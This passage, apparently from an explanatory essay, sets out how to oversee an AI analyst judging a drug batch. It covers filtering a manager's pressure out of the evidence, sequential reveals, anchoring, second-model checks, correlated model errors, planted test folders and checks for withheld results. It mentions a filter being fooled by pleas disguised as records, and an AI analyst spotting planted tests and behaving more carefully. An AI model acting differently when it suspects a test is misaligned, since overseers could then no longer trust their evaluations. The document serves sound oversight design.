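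But a filter can remove too much. When Liu and Gao deleted every assurance from their code analyser's notes, the models did no better where the assurances had been false, and the share of vulnerabilities they found fell by 10 percentage points where the notes had been true. A claim that someone can check is therefore worth keeping, along with the result of the check. On the functions Liu and Gao used to develop their separate checking step, accuracy under false assurances rose by 13 points when the model was shown which claims the code contradicted, but by only 6 points when those claims were removed without notice.

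The checker was also biased, rejecting 45% of the true warnings that the code didn't guarantee something but only 2% of the true statements that a safeguard was present. A similar checker in the drug plant might reject a true warning about the batch, so a person should review any warning it rejects.

The filter can also be fooled, because it is a language model that reads the manager's whole message. It might let through a plea formatted as a numbered quality record. Evidence and pressure can also appear in the same sentence, as in "anyone who has read this log knows the batch is fine". The filter is safer if it copies records word for word instead of summarising them, because a summary is more likely to include the manager's opinion.

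The company can test the filter by giving it two versions of the message, one calling the batch clean and the other calling it contaminated. The analyst should receive the same material both times. The test wouldn't catch a filter that dropped the same important record from both versions.

### Committing to a first reading

A fresh run of the analyst now reads only the laboratory records. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the overseer starts 20 runs instead of one, and their average estimate of the chance of contamination is 80%. A laboratory couldn't repeat an examination this way with one examiner, who can form a first impression of a print only once.

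The analyst also has to write down what would change its conclusion. Software can reveal that a calibration log exists without showing its contents. With the figures used earlier, the analyst should write that a logged fault would lower the probability of contamination to 29% and that a log with no fault would raise it to 88%. When the log arrives, the overseer can compare the analyst's revision with the prediction it made before seeing the contents.

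Experiments suggest that such predictions are valuable but hard for models to make. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, to find a hidden fault in simulated networks of invented genes. The models could raise, lower or block each gene's activity and observe the effect. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

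The models then read complete experimental records. When they were also given two possible causes and each one's predicted result for every experiment, they chose the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they chose correctly only 51% to 74% of the time. An analyst may therefore read the calibration log correctly and still misjudge what a fault would mean for the batch. A chemist should check the analyst's predictions before anyone opens the log, while nobody knows which conclusion a mistake would favour.

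Written predictions also guard against changing a belief because of an uninformative result. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that couldn't distinguish between two causes, because the causes predicted nearly the same reading. Depending on the model, 5 to 13 of these results still led it to abandon its current hypothesis. If the drug analyst has already written that clean and contaminated batches would give the same result on some test, the overseer can question any change of belief that follows that test.

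### Revealing the rest in order

The software now reveals the remaining material. The company's records suggest that this manager approves clean batches 1.5 times as often as contaminated ones, so the manager's opinion should move the analyst a little. The log might look like this:

| Item revealed | Expected chance of contamination | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory records | | 80% |
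| Calibration log showing a fault | 29% | 29% |
| Manager's opinion after inspecting the batch | 21% | 9% |

The analyst handled the calibration log well but gave too much weight to the manager's approval. A fall from 29% to 9% would be right if the manager approved clean batches about four times as often as contaminated ones. If the gap between 21% and 9% is larger than the usual variation between runs, someone should review it.

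The format comes from linear sequential unmasking, which uses the order to protect a human examiner's clean first reading. The company can get a clean first reading from a new run at any time, so it mainly needs the order to find out which item changed the answer. If two items seem to depend on each other, it can try a different order.

Forensic proposals also limit how far an examiner may change a confident reading. The equivalent for an AI analyst would be sending large, unexpected changes to a person. This is only an analogy, because the experiments on AI models haven't tested where to set such a limit.

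### Anchoring on the first answer

Seeing its own earlier answer can make an AI analyst reluctant to change its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city and, in most conditions, received advice from a supposed second model with a stated accuracy. It changed its mind 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model.

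But hiding the first answer can make a model give too much weight to advice that contradicts it. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with what Bayes' rule required. When the advice contradicted a hidden first answer, Gemma's confidence in that answer ended up 30 percentage points too low on average. When the answer was visible, it ended up about 9 points too high. Gemma's bias toward its own visible answer happened to cancel much of the error from overweighting contradiction.

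The pipeline should therefore use both methods. Each reading in the log can come from new runs that see all the records released so far but not the analyst's earlier verdict, so that verdict can't anchor them. Comparing each reading with the written prediction then helps to catch an overreaction.

A model's answer to one question can also affect its answer to another. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) filled in a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another, such as whether it is mainly a hobby. Across 22 open-weight models, changing the first answer from "yes" to "no" shifted answers to the second question, though not always in the same direction. The conversations contained no instruction to be consistent. If the drug analyst has to judge both the laboratory's procedures and the batch, it is safer to ask about them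 in separate runs that share only the records, not the answers.

Committing first helped models use true notes in Liu and Gao's experiments. When a model audited the code before seeing the analyser's notes and then reconsidered, true notes raised its accuracy by 5 points on the development functions. None of the other ways of presenting the notes made true ones measurably useful. But committing first did little against false assurances, and combining it with the separate check gave a smaller gain than the check alone. In the two forensic experiments on ordering, an early reading didn't protect people's later judgements either.

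The first reading also mustn't end the investigation. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) studied models that received medical evidence in stages and could submit a diagnosis at any point. In 49% to 78% of the cases where a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, it ranked the correct one first after seeing enough evidence. However, the prompt left out the earlier diagnosis, so the result shows what the models could have concluded with more evidence, but not whether they would have abandoned a diagnosis they had already made.

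### Agents on long tasks

Restarting is harder when the analyst has spent hours investigating. If an AI agent has searched a plant's files, run calculations and questioned staff, a fresh copy without that context might repeat the work. But the context may also contain 40 messages from the manager and the agent's own early guesses, which could bias the copy.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests keeping only the details that matter for the current task, and detecting drift by comparing answers from long conversations with answers from new ones. For the drug company, the agent could pass on the records it found and a list of what it searched, without its conclusion or the conversation. A fresh run would then judge the batch from those materials.

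Gogleva and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support. When the seven models investigated the networks themselves, they correctly diagnosed 9% to 58% of the cases in which a rival explanation could be ruled out. When they read finished records of other investigations into the same cases, they got 37% to 77% right. Almost all of those records came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the weaker models probably benefited from its better choice of experiments as well as from only having to read.

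A fresh reader also lacks any evidence that was never put in the file. When the models chose their own experiments, 24.1% of their choices could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of random choices. If the drug agent looked only for signs of instrument error, a fresh run will see a file full of them. The overseer can at least see from the list of searches that the agent never opened the production records.

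### Checking with a second model

The forensic reason for blind verification also applies to AI pipelines. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 business messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the earlier label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. When given false labels for 167 messages it had otherwise classified correctly, it adopted the false label for 17.

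Some deference could be reasonable, because GPT-4.1 wasn't told that the labels were wrong. But if the model defers, its agreement adds little evidence that the label is right, as with a fingerprint verifier who knows the first examiner's answer. An instruction to disregard the earlier label prevented the fall in accuracy on these messages, but a similar warning had no effect in a separate scoring task. Leaving the label out is simpler, and the company can do this every time because the second model has no colleagues who could reveal it.

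A second copy of the analyst is a weaker check than a second person. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that correct and confidently wrong behaviour can look equally stable across repeated runs, so 20 identical answers show only that the analyst is consistent. A different model is probably a better check than a copy, because it should have some different weaknesses.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper Gemini model did no better than the original model checking its own work.

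Song's comparison is also less reliable than it looks, because the automatic scoring may have missed some of the original model's correct findings. In one set of reviews, most of that model's comments were in English, while the answer key was in Korean. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

### How often different models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. This makes it hard for the drug company to choose a second model, because a weak one misses errors and a strong one is more likely to make the same errors as the first.

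*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in models' errors. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A company that settled disagreements by voting could therefore get worse answers than its best analyst would give alone.

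Two models can make the same error without sharing training, because some questions lead many models to the same wrong answer, just as some pairs of fingerprints mislead many examiners. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often two models agree on a wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question agree. The pair's excess over that baseline shows how much the company might gain by choosing a less similar model. But how far to trust an agreement between two models depends on how often they make the same error, whatever the cause.

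Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If n forecasts have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, the error variance of their average, as a share of the variance for one forecast, is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Averaging three models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of a single model's error variance. Averaging three independent forecasters would leave 33%, so consulting all three models adds little.

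The paper's typical figure for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research, not from the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because most sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The comparison probably exaggerates how much more alike the models are than people.

An overseer who reviews only the claims on which two models disagree will miss the errors that both make. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) offers a better design. A second model rechecked 300 claims that the first had accepted and disagreed with 11. A clinical expert, who saw neither model's verdicts, then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the 289 on which the models agreed. Two errors among the 89 would have suggested about six or seven among the 289.

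The drug company could do the same with a chemist, who should sometimes start from the original records instead of the filtered folder. In the cardiology study, the second model used the same retrieved passages as the first, and two models can agree simply because they read the same incomplete material.

### Mixing in batches with known answers

The company can also test the whole pipeline with old batches whose condition later became clear. It can put an old folder back into the queue with a plea attached, or replace the calibration log with a false one. A convincing digital folder is much easier to make than a bullet that seems to have passed through a person. The company can also run each folder many times, with and without the plea.

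Although an AI analyst is easy to rerun, testing it still requires a variety of cases. Running 30 old batches 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 30 batches. The answers can show precisely how the analyst behaves on those batches, but the batches may not include a rare kind of contamination.

A model may also recognise a test. Houston's analysts spotted some mock cases by their neat handwriting, and an AI analyst might notice an old batch number or a manager whose name appears nowhere else in the records. If it then becomes more careful, the test will make it look safer than it is. The company could shuffle 50 real folders with 50 planted ones and ask a separate copy of the model to sort the real from the planted. A copy that guessed would usually get 40 to 60 right, so a score of 75 would mean the planted folders were too easy to spot.

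A score near 50 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the analyst might notice a clue during its work that the sorting copy missed. The evidence for hidden tests comes from forensic laboratories, so using them on AI analysts also relies on analogy.

### Checking what the manager left out

None of these steps would catch the manager who ran ten screening tests and sent only the three that passed. The filter would correctly classify the results as records. The analyst would update on them correctly, and the log would attribute the change to genuine evidence. A second model reading the same folder would probably agree. Blinding would not help, because the analyst has to see the test results to do its job. Planted batches might show that selected evidence can fool the pipeline, but not that this happened here.

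Someone has to look outside the folder to catch this. For each important item, the company should establish who created it, when, and how it reached the analyst. Software could fetch the calibration log from the instrument's database and compare it with the manager's copy, which would expose a simple forgery. A digital signature could show that nobody had altered the file since it was signed, but it could not show that the other seven results exist.

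The pipeline should make checking a claim against its source a separate task with its own answer, such as "matches the instrument's record" or "no original found", rather than just display the source. Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of code beside each of the analyser's claims. This didn't help the models resist false assurances, because they didn't use lines that contradicted a claim unless the researchers asked them to check.

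The company also has to check for missing test results. Numbering the tests makes gaps easy to spot. If the tests aren't numbered, the overseer can ask how many the plant ran on the batch, who chose them and where the other results are. Relying on the analyst to raise these questions would be unwise, because models in earlier experiments seldom flagged true statements as missing important context. The pipeline can send the questions automatically for every batch, which also avoids singling out a manager for suspicion.

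The best answers come from records the manager doesn't control. If the storeroom issued ten test kits for the batch and the folder contains three results, the overseer knows to look for seven more. This check can fail if the manager bought kits privately or staff used some for training. The forensic equivalent would be to ask the police how many prints they collected, as well as checking whether the examiner read one correctly.

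Not answering is evidence too. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the manager is hiding failed tests. Honest managers ignore a request for the full list of tests 10% of the time because they are busy, while managers who are hiding failed tests ignore it 80% of the time. If this manager doesn't reply, the chance that he or she is hiding failed tests rises to 47%. The company should then hold the batch and get the list from the laboratory.
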